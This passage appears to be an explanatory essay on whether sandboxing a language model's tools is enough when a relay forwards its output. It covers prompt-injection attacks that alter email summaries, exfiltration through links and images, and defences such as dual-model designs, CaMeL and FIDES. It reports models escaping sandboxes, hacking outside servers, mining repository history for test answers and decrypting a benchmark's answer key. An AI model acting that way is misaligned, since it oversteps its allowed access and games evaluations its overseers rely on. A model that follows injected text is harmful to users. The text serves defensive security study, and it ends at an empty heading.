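# Is sandboxing a model's tools enough when a relay still forwards what it writes?

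## The parts: a sandboxed model, a relay and a reader

In computer security, a sandbox is a controlled environment for running software that its operator does not fully trust. According to *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a sandboxed program usually has only the permissions it needs and no access to the file system or the network. The entry's example is the Java applet, a small program that a web page could run inside a visitor's browser.

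Developers now put language models in sandboxes too. A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which are functions it can call to search a mailbox, run a command or make a payment. The sandbox is an enforced boundary on what those tools can read, change, run or contact. A strict sandbox may allow the model no tools at all, but other software must still deliver its text somewhere for the model to be useful. Security researchers disagree about how much harm the delivered text can do and how far fixed delivery rules or filters reduce that harm.

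The relay is any trusted component that passes what the sandboxed model wrote to someone or something outside. It is usually routine code, such as a script that posts a notification. The reader is the recipient, which may be another model, an ordinary program or a person. Authority is what the reader is able and permitted to do after reading. For example, a false sentence about an invoice does much more harm if the reader can pay the invoice than if the reader can only file it.

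The best-known way to corrupt such a message is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that a developer meant it to treat as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by sending commands and data separately. David C doubts that this approach can fully fix language models, because a model predicts what comes next in a single run of text, with no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

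### One email, step by step

An office assistant can be built from two models. The quarantined model reads incoming email. It has no shell (a command line for running other programs), files or network connection, and it can only return a summary. The relay passes that summary to the main agent, which controls the calendar and payment tools and never sees the email itself. The term "quarantined" comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), but his design is stricter and shows the main agent only a placeholder for the summary. *L3M* (2026) describes a similar design for bug reports, in which a disposable sub-agent with no project files or network access reads the untrusted page and can return only one word from a fixed list. Passing on a prose summary is less restrictive than either design, but more useful for most office work.

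Suppose a supplier writes that Tuesday's meeting has moved to Thursday at ten and that a €1,200 invoice is due at the end of the month.

1. A short script hands the text of the email to a fresh session of the quarantined model, together with a fixed request to summarise it.
2. The quarantined model writes two sentences, one about the meeting and one about the invoice. The script then closes the session.
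3. The relay copies the two sentences into the main agent's context, the running text that a model reads before each step it takes.
4. The main agent reads them next to the user's standing request, which is to keep the calendar current and pay known suppliers on time. It decides to move the meeting and schedule a payment.
5. The calendar and payment services carry out both decisions with the user's credentials.

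An attacker could instead send an email with a line that a person would not notice, containing an instruction for whatever model reads it. If the quarantined model follows that instruction, the summary in step 2 changes and might, for example, give a different bank account for the invoice. Steps 3 to 5 run exactly as before. The relay delivers the summary as designed, and the main agent receives a plausible sentence from a component that its own developers built, even though nothing has escaped the sandbox.

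### What the sandbox stops and what it leaves

The sandbox stops the hijacked model from running code, opening the user's files or contacting the attacker's server directly, however the model behaves. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the boundary of an agent's environment, offers guarantees even against a fully adversarial agent, provided that the monitored channels are the only ones and that the monitor and its host machine work correctly. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies the same logic to passwords and keys, which cannot leak from a sandbox they never enter, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker.

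That leaves the summary, which the quarantined model controls entirely. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) discuss an email and calendar assistant much like this one and note that a quarantined model "can still produce attacker-controlled output". The summary can give a wrong date, sum or account number. It can also contain a new instruction for the main agent, which is a language model with the same weakness. A link can hold data in its address, and opening it sends that data to the server it points to. An image can do the same without a click, as soon as the reader's screen displays it.

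The summary can also leave things out. If the supplier's email warned of a fraud and the summary omits the warning, the reader sees an ordinary short summary, and a filter that inspects the text has nothing to detect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list hiding information from the user among an attacker's goals, along with stealing data and sending mail in the user's name.

A stronger sandbox changes little of this. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practitioner's guide, describes a tool that fetches issue reports from the code-hosting site GitHub. Running the tool in a container (an isolated environment with its own limits on files and network access) protects against faults in the tool, but the tool still passes on an attacker's issue report word for word. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agent code, likewise attributes a growing class of agent failures to untrusted data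 rather than untrusted code.

A quarantined model can leak only the information it is given. If that is a single email from a stranger, the model can leak nothing the stranger does not already know. But developers often want better summaries, so they add earlier messages in the thread or the user's notes on the supplier, which an attacker could steal.

### Two threats

The false account number came from an outsider, but a summary can also go wrong without one. Anthropic sorts the risks of its agents into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. The user of the email assistant is already authorised to pay, so the forwarded summary matters mainly for the other two risks.

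In a hijack, hostile text misdirects a cooperative model. Training reduces the risk. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The higher figure is more relevant to an inbox because anyone can send a hundred emails, although an outsider may get little feedback to adapt to.

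A capable model pursuing its own aim can misbehave without being prompted by hostile text. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to finish a task, search a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. In these mild cases, the model went too far in pursuing a goal that somebody had given it. They show that a model can find a route its developers forgot to forbid. They are not evidence that a model would summarise honestly for months and then lie about one invoice, which is what worries people who study AI deception.

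A hijacked model and a model with its own aim call for different defences. A developer can guard against a hijack by labelling data by its source and keeping strangers' text away from any model with authority. An email from the user's own accountant would pass that check, as it should. The check doesn't help against a model with its own aim, which can distort an honest email from the accountant as easily as a dishonest one from a stranger. The developer then has to distrust the quarantined model's output whatever its input, and compare its summaries with the original emails. Testing a model for honesty before deployment, however, does little against a hijack, because an honest model can still follow a stranger's instruction.

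### Three harms

Most of the security literature begins with the harm of leaked secrets. *Agentic AI and Security* describes an attack on a company whose issue tracker automatically took in support tickets from the public. One ticket contained instructions for the assistant reading it to look for credentials and record them in a comment, which the public could read. In the email example, the summary goes to the main agent and not to the attacker, so a secret gets out only if the main agent sends it on or somebody opens a link.

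Wrongful actions, such as a payment to the wrong account or a deleted appointment, come from the main agent's tools. The damage from these actions grows with the agent's authority. Without the payment tool, the same false summary would at worst cause a wrong calendar entry and confuse a supplier.

A summary can mislead the person who reads it. Figueroa (2025) reported in *Phishing For Gemini* that hidden text in an email could make Google's Gemini model add a false security warning to its summary, styled as a notice from Google. Google said it had not seen the trick in real use, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. Limiting the main agent's tools would not prevent this attack, because it needs no tool call or stolen data and relies on a deceived reader to act with their own authority.

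### Confinement and confusion, 1973 and 1988

Both halves of the problem appear in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which imagines a customer who hands data to a service, a program that belongs to somebody else. Lampson saw that even with all unauthorised access blocked, the service could harm the customer by not performing as advertised or by leaking the data to its owner. He called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. Forbidding the service to call any other program would be sufficient, but he judged that rule "quite impractical", since even innocent requests to the operating system can carry information.

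Lampson sorted the possible leaks by channel. Some leaks run through storage that the service can write and another program can read. Others run through legitimate channels, which exist to carry information, such as the bill that the service's owner must receive. The rest run through covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, the service might vary its load on the machine while another program measures the changes in the machine's speed. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed letting the customer determine what goes into them. The customer could, for instance, work out the bill from a published tariff. Where that is too demanding, he suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry.

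The email summary is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, since everyone means it to carry information. His definition forbids a confined program from transmitting anything to any program except its caller. In the email assistant, the payment tool is on the caller's side, so even a perfect solution to the confinement problem would still let the dangerous message through. That message falls under the other injury he describes, a service that does not perform as advertised, and for this he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He took some comfort that the customer keeps the incorrect output as evidence, but the customer may not discover that an invoice is false until after the money has gone.

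*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes bad requests getting in, whereas Lampson worried about data getting out. Hardy's story, which he calls "nearly true", concerns a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. Because the compiler had permission, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing file.

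The compiler used its own authority over that file on behalf of a user who had none, and it had no way to tell its authority from the user's. Hardy argued that checking file names would not have fixed this, because the list of sensitive files keeps growing and some requests to write in that directory are legitimate. He proposed capabilities instead, which are tokens that identify a file and grant access to it. The compiler would use its own token for the statistics and the user's token for the debugging output, and the user would have no token for the billing file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined such attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* and related the definition to information-flow integrity, which is roughly the requirement that untrusted inputs not influence trusted results.

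The main agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it acts with the user's authority on words that a stranger may have chosen. But Hardy's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, and could attach a different token to each. A language model takes in the user's request and the stranger's summary as one text, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends that a model processing somebody's information should hold only that person's privileges. Applied strictly to the summary as well as the email, this rule would stop the main agent from paying any invoice mailed from outside, even though it was built partly to pay invoices.

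There are three competing views of the forwarded message. The first is that enforced limits on what a model can reach provide most of the protection, and a message from a model with no access to anything is only a small remaining risk. The second is that fixed routes and separated models can close the gap the sandbox leaves, by keeping trusted and untrusted data apart according to origin. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) counts this approach among the most principled defences. The third is that the risk remains as long as free text reaches a reader with authority, and grows where a system trusts messages between agents by default. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) places this failure of default trust at the boundary between agents.

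## The case that the sandbox is the protection that matters

The case for putting the sandbox first starts from the difference between harm a model can do directly and harm that depends on a reader. A hijacked model with a shell and a network connection can delete a folder or copy a customer list to a stranger's server before anyone notices. A false account number in a summary moves no money unless a person or system with the power to pay reads it and accepts it. Once a developer has taken away the shell, the files and the network, an attacker who controls the model still has to get a reader to act, and the reader may refuse.

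The boundary also holds regardless of why the model acts. Anthropic separates defences that shape what a model tends to do, such as training and classifiers (programs that flag suspicious text or actions), from limits on what it is able to do. Every classifier misses something, but an operating system can block all connections to unlisted servers, so the developer does not need to know why the model tried to connect.

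Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduces a sandbox for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, explains that a sandbox must limit both file and network access. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it could read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

An agent can use a key that stays outside the sandbox. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the program that uploads finished code holds only a limited credential. A proxy, an intermediary that the traffic must pass through, checks that credential and the code's destination before attaching the real credential. Willison (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Deno Sandbox, a commercial product, where code inside the sandbox has a placeholder and a proxy substitutes the real key on calls to an approved address. A hijacked agent can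 misuse either connection while it is open, but it can't steal the real key because it never holds it.

### Anthropic's figures on approval and phishing

Claude Code at first relied on its users for protection. It could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, according to its usage data, and that they paid less attention the more requests they saw. The company then added a sandbox, which lets the agent write inside the project folder and denies it network access by default. Requests fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to a figure it first published in 2025.

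The two figures support the claim that a person who has to answer a stream of routine questions is a poor guard, and that a fixed boundary can make most of those questions unnecessary. Neither figure counts attacks, and the 84% measures only interruptions. Most requests from a coding agent are presumably harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too, and Anthropic does not report how many harmful ones got through.

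In an internal phishing exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee with an ordinary-looking email that asked for help running a prompt in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 retries. Anthropic's model-level defences depend on what the user wants, and because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. The company concludes that only controls on the environment work in such a case: blocking the outgoing transfer, whatever its purpose, and restricting file access so that the agent cannot reach the credentials.

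Twenty-five runs of one prompt show how reliably that prompt worked, but very little about how often such attacks succeed in general. Anthropic's explanation matters more than the count because it applies quite directly to forwarded messages. The employee was in effect a relay, passing a stranger's text to an agent with authority, and the agent trusted the text more because the employee delivered it. The controls Anthropic recommends would have applied to the agent that read the text, which in the email assistant is the main agent, not the quarantined model. Similar controls on the main agent would stop it from sending the user's files to an unknown server, but not from paying a false invoice, because its developers gave it a tool for paying invoices.

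The obvious alternative to a sandbox is better screening of the agent's actions. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a classifier to approve actions, and it catches roughly 83% of those in which the agent oversteps its task. The security researcher Johann Rehberger claims an 80% success rate for an attack on auto mode. In a few of his runs, the classifier let a malicious program start and then blocked Claude's attempt to shut it down. Willison, who reported this, agrees with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. Willison later accepted a reader's correction that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed a hostile instruction. The correction somewhat strengthens the case for sandboxes, because they limit file and network access whether or not the model has followed such an instruction.

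Sandboxes have drawbacks, which is why companies keep building classifiers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because developers must configure each new capability. Anthropic also found that isolating one of its products in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, also kept out customers' security monitoring software.

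### Were the sandboxes of summer 2026 badly built?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached the internet during security tests and hacked outside companies' servers (Harvard Gazette, *When AI goes rogue*, 2026). These incidents look like strong evidence against relying on sandboxes, but a common reply was that those sandboxes were poor.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* gives that reply in full. Its author is the chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion that better environments are the remedy. He argues that OpenAI's incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox, and he uses a public scoring scheme, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, to say what "properly" means. The scheme grades each boundary from 0 to 4:

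- 0: nothing enforces the boundary.
- 1: the boundary depends on cooperation, and a program inside can ignore it.
- 2: software enforces it, and a program inside cannot bypass it, but an operator could change it.
- 3: the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces it irreversibly.
- 4: the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox at all.

He scores OpenAI's network boundary at about 2 and its credential protection at 0 or 1. He concedes that OpenAI has published too little to score most of the rest.

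People without his commercial interest reached similar conclusions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the OpenAI escape a "classic containment failure". A security expert asked in The Stack why the test environment had any way out, and suggested that people or separate agents fetch the software packages and leave them in a read-only location. Anthropic's incidents fit the argument even better because its models did not have to break out. According to the company's review, quoted by Willison, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the connection on.

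The OpenAI case is harder to classify. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sets out the sequence in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* The agents' only permitted exit was a proxy for downloading software packages, and they got through it with a chain of zero-days, flaws the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. No operator could have patched those. But an OpenAI team saw an agent misusing the proxy in late May and did nothing. After the proxy crashed in early July, the company rebuilt the system without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, and by 19 July the agents had administrator rights on a research cluster. OpenAI could have prevented much of the later damage by ordinary means. The first breach is weaker evidence of carelessness, though OpenAI chose to route everything through one complicated program. The security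 writer Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, describes the same sandbox as secure and calls attempts at control futile.

The "badly built" argument can also become circular, since anyone can call a sandbox bad after a model escapes it. Scores published in advance would prevent that, but the Coder executive admits that nearly every score in the taxonomy comes from reading documentation rather than hands-on tests. Willison complains that sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

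Better configuration is also less sufficient than it was at the start of the year. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reported in March that, in tests by the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, every successful container escape used a known misconfiguration or a published flaw. In August the security firm Trail of Bits found that an ordinary virtual machine did not contain a cyber-capable model, as Schneier (2026) noted in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

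The quarantined model that reads email is much easier to contain than any of these agents because it can't run commands. The agents could, and they used that ability to search for flaws in the software around them. The script that copies out the model's summary could have a bug, but it gives an attacker very little to exploit. It is therefore reasonable to assume that this sandbox works and ask what an attacker can do with the summary alone.

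### Who is responsible for the output?

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* is unusually explicit on this point. Its authors are the chip maker's AI Red Team, specialists who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and their subject is coding agents that a prompt injection has hijacked. They require three controls:

- block network connections except to known-good locations;
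- block writes to files outside the project folder;
- block writes to configuration files anywhere.

The team recommends several more measures, such as hiding files outside the project folder and keeping secrets away from the agent. A note excludes inaccurate or maliciously altered output, which the team considers the user's responsibility.

A good argument for dividing the work this way is that an operating system can detect whether a program has opened a file, but not whether an invoice is genuine. The user can often tell, because they know the supplier. A developer can read and test an agent's code, and ask a colleague to review it, before anyone relies on it. If the sandbox also had to check whether every sentence was true, it would need a model to do so, and would lose the certainty that made it attractive.

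But the division assumes that users are attentive, and most of the evidence for sandboxes suggests they are not. NVIDIA warns in its guidance that developers grow used to approval requests and accept risky actions without reviewing them, and Anthropic interprets its 93% figure the same way. People who stop reading short requests to run a command probably won't read every summary carefully either, especially when nearly all the summaries are accurate.

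NVIDIA's rule about configuration files also fits poorly with the exclusion. A configuration file is only text, but it is dangerous because other programs later read it and act on it, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore forbids the agent to change such files, even if the user approves the change in the coding tool. The rule strictly controls output read by a machine with authority, and the main agent in the email assistant is also such a machine, since it reads whatever the quarantined model writes and has authority to act.

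SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* draws the boundary more widely, around every system that can "receive, trust, or act on the agent's output". Its writer belongs to a security team that presented seven cases in which a restricted agent in a popular coding tool escaped its sandbox by interacting with trusted software outside. The team may have an interest in selling wider protection, and a sandbox escape is a different failure from a false summary. Still, the cases show that trusted software outside a sandbox can give a confined agent power that the sandbox had denied it.

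Anthropic's position has moved in the same direction. In 2025 it wrote that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", with no effect on the user's overall security. By May 2026 it had reported a case in which data left through an approved domain while the sandbox worked as designed. It also warned about systems in which one agent reads untrusted material and reports to a main agent. If the main agent trusts the report more than the raw material because the report came from the developer's own component, the report becomes a new route for prompt injection.

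NVIDIA's division of labour is therefore reasonable for a coding agent whose work goes to a developer, the setting it was written for. It is incomplete when applied to a relay. In the email assistant, the user may see nothing until the payment has gone through, and nobody else is responsible for checking the summary.

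## The case that fixed routes and separated models close the gap

If a developer can't count on anyone to check the summary, they can build the system to depend on it less. The main agent in the email assistant is dangerous because it both reads a stranger's words and decides what to do with the user's money. Several designs separate those two jobs. One model decides what to do without seeing the email, a second only reads it, and ordinary code moves values between them along fixed routes.

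Beurer-Kellner and colleagues aim to make it impossible for any untrusted text an agent reads to trigger an action with harmful side effects. One of their simpler designs is a fixed plan. If the user wants today's schedule sent to the boss, the agent commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before it opens the calendar. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole body of the email. Three better-known designs try to limit that remaining influence.

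### Willison's two models

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in April 2023. The privileged model takes requests from the user and holds the tools. Willison assumes that the quarantined model, which again has no tools, may "go rogue at any moment". Between them sits a controller, an ordinary program that runs the tools and stores the results under names such as $VAR1. The controller is the relay in this design. The email example runs as follows:

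1. The user asks for a summary of the supplier's latest email, and the controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
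4. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the controller substitutes the summary when it displays the reply to the user.

A hidden instruction in the email can still corrupt $VAR2. But the privileged model never reads $VAR2, so it can't follow the instruction, and a stranger can no longer make the assistant delete mail or start a payment that nobody requested. Willison's one exception is that the controller may show the privileged model an answer after checking that it exactly matches one of a fixed set of categories.

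The drawback is that the privileged model can't react to what it hasn't read. If the user says "deal with my mail", it doesn't know whether the email concerns a meeting or an invoice. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build and less pleasant to use than an ordinary assistant, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the purpose of separating the models.

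The pattern also has a gap that Willison learned about two years later. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. The privileged model plans to have the quarantined model extract the account number as $VAR3 and the amount as $VAR4, then to call the payment tool with both. If the quarantined model has been hijacked, it puts the attacker's account number in $VAR3, and the controller pays the attacker even though every step is one the user wanted.

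### CaMeL: a program written before anyone reads the email

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), where they presented a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

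```
email   = get_latest_email("supplier")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Which account?", email)
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("How much?", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program one line at a time and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The account number came from the email, so it inherits the email's tags. The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, but they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities were tokens that granted access to a file.

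Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A sensible policy would allow payments only to accounts the user has already approved. The attacker's account isn't approved, so the interpreter stops and asks the user. A payment to the supplier's usual account goes through without a prompt.

A policy protects only the values it covers. If it checks the account but not the amount, a hijacked model can still raise a payment to the real supplier from €1,200 to €12,000. A genuine invoice from a new supplier triggers the same approval request as a fraudulent one, because both account numbers came from an unfamiliar email. In a passage Willison quotes, CaMeL's designers write that prompt injection is "not fully solved". They concede that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who see too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything. Anthropic's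 approval figures suggest that this second concern is justified.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, explains that because the privileged model writes the program first, it must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. An ordinary agent can look at the result and adapt, but CaMeL needs a description of the result's format in advance, and the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked one. Developers can add these descriptions with modest effort and only need to do so once. Writing the program first also helps privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model never sees the email, which a smaller model on the user's own machine could read.

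### FIDES: labels for secrecy and integrity

Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop. Its planner, the equivalent of the privileged model, chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a whole program at the start. FIDES relies on information-flow control, which means labelling data by origin and permitted readers, and checking the labels before each action. Each piece of data has two labels, with a rule for combining them:

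- **Integrity.** Data is either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from several pieces of data is untrusted if any one of them is.
- **Secrecy.** The label is the set of people who may read the data. Anything derived from several pieces may go only to people who may read all of them. If {A, B, C} may read one document and {B, C, D} may read another, a text based on both has the label {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

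Combining data can therefore make it less trusted or reduce its permitted readers, but never make it more trusted or add readers. A model's output receives the combined label of everything in the model's context, since nobody can reliably tell which words influenced the answer.

Two policies use these labels. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if trusted data alone determined the choice of tool and all its arguments (the values passed to it). The secrecy policy allows data to go to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people who may read the data.

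FIDES uses Willison's variables only when a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the planner's current context. It stores the result as a variable and shows the planner only the name. The planner can then query a quarantined model about the variable or read it directly. If it reads an untrusted variable, its whole context becomes untrusted from then on.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the supplier's email as a message in Slack, a workplace chat service. The planner fetches the email, has a quarantined model summarise it, and passes the summary to the messaging tool without reading it. FIDES permits this call because the planner chose the tool and the recipient before any untrusted text entered its context, and because the user is allowed to read the email. If the planner then reads the summary and tries to schedule a payment, FIDES blocks the payment, even if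 the email is honest, because untrusted text could have influenced the decision to pay.

The secrecy labels can also prevent mistakes when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to reply to his unanswered emails. One is from Priya, with a preview of the sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply would go out automatically.

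For payments, however, Costa and colleagues tested a weaker integrity policy than the one they define. It checks whether trusted data led to the choice of tool but ignores the labels on the arguments. If the user asks for the invoice to be paid and the planner passes an unopened variable containing the account number, that policy allows the payment, even though a stranger may have chosen the number. CaMeL's designers found the same gap in the dual-model pattern. The stricter policy would block the payment, and a developer using FIDES can also require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body. The labels make such rules possible, but someone still has to choose the right rule for each argument of each tool.

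### AgentDojo and the cost in lost tasks

Most of these designs have been tested on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 tasks that a user might set, such as paying a bill described in a text file, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending as much of the user's money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

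AgentDojo reports how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Ordinary code scores each run by checking the agent's output and the final state of the mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

The first version of the FIDES paper, from May 2025, reports results for two OpenAI models. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspecting them by hand. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables stopped most attacks and the policy checks stopped the rest.

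The table shows the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs with o1, the stronger of the two models.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

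When each environment is weighted by its number of tasks, the ordinary agent completes about 81% of tasks and FIDES about 62%, so the protected agent completes roughly a quarter fewer. With GPT-4o the drop is larger, from about 82% to 52%, partly because GPT-4o often confused the variable names.

Better models can't recover all of the lost tasks. In about 44% of the banking tasks, the planner has to look at data before it can choose its next step. If FIDES completed all the others and none of these, it would score 56%, almost exactly its score with o1. In many of the blocked tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues didn't include in these tests an option that could recover some of the blocked tasks, in which the planner reads only a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model.

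The result of zero successful attacks also has limits. AgentDojo doesn't label which data is trustworthy, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field in which the benchmark hides an attack. A developer working with a real mailbox has no list of such fields. The attack they used also tells the agent to make particular tool calls, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that only change the account number in a payment the user did request. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves warn that a fragile defence that stops any one known attack is extremely easy to build, and that a fair test has to adapt the attack to the defence.

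Other researchers have since run CaMeL on the same benchmark. In *SecureClaw* (2026), no attack succeeded against CaMeL in 629 cases, but it completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks when no attack was present. The paper's own system completed 59 and let four attacks through. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it and were comparing it with their own system, so 29 may well be an underestimate. But CaMeL also failed to complete many tasks in tests by Garby and colleagues, who present a rival system too.

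Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category of tests succeeded. In two other trials, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that would carry out whatever instructions the file contained. That program gave the attacker control even though the privileged model had never read any hostile text. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack. These results are strong evidence that separating the models is not enough without a policy on what may pass between them.

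AgentDojo may also overstate how well agents designed to plan ahead perform. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which tasks are longer, plans have to change along the way, and other people's instructions are sometimes helpful. An agent that settles its plan before reading anything can't easily follow helpful instructions it finds later.

### What the designs guarantee

The formal guarantee in the FIDES paper is that the system can enforce explicit secrecy, which means the agent never copies a secret into anything an outsider can see. Suppose two versions of the user's data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secrets, so they look identical to an outsider. Let g be the effect of one particular sequence of tool calls on that data. Under explicit secrecy, g(d₁) and g(d₂) also look identical to the outsider.

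Explicit secrecy doesn't cover the choice of which sequence of actions to take. Suppose the assistant writes to one supplier when the user's bank balance is high and to another when it is low. An outsider who sees which supplier received an email learns something about the balance, even though neither email mentions it. Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover the timing and size of network traffic, which are covert channels in Lampson's sense. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would cover the choice of sequence, but it would essentially forbid the agent from using any outward-facing tool after reading anything secret.

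For integrity, the strict policy ensures that no untrusted data influences a consequential action, but not that the quarantined model's answers are correct. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that contains an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. FIDES would deliver that summary to the user without breaking a rule.

Attacks that change only what a user reads are outside the guarantee. One AgentDojo attack makes the travel assistant gush about a place the attacker has chosen. Costa and colleagues write that they "do not protect against such attacks", because the attack neither changes the planner's actions nor leaks a secret. The text keeps its untrusted label, which an app could use to block the text or display a warning, though whether a warning would help depends on the reader.

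Similar attacks still succeed against CaMeL. According to Garby and colleagues, two did so in its designers' own tests. In one, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted this as a success for the attacker because its scoring searches the output for a particular string. In the other, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the document contained an instruction to make a payment. CaMeL's designers place that case outside the threats they set out to stop. Garby and colleagues found that much the same cases remained in four separate systems, and suggest that they reflect a limit of information-flow control in general rather than a weakness of any one design.

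I find that reading persuasive for the email assistant, where paying an invoice means doing what a stranger's document says.

The labels can show that an account number came from outside, but the account numbers on legitimate invoices come from outside too. Distinguishing a fraudulent number from a legitimate one requires something the user already trusts, such as a list of approved payees.

The guarantees also don't cover a quarantined model that pursues its own aim, because FIDES labels the model's answer according to what the model read, even if the answer distorts it. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which limits what agents can delegate to one another, comes closer to testing this threat. Its evaluation inserted the malicious tool call directly, as if the model were already working against the user. In a test of 609 cases, no attempt to steal data succeeded, but 18 other attacks did. A scripted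 call only roughly approximates a model that chooses when to attack.

### Successors and products in 2026

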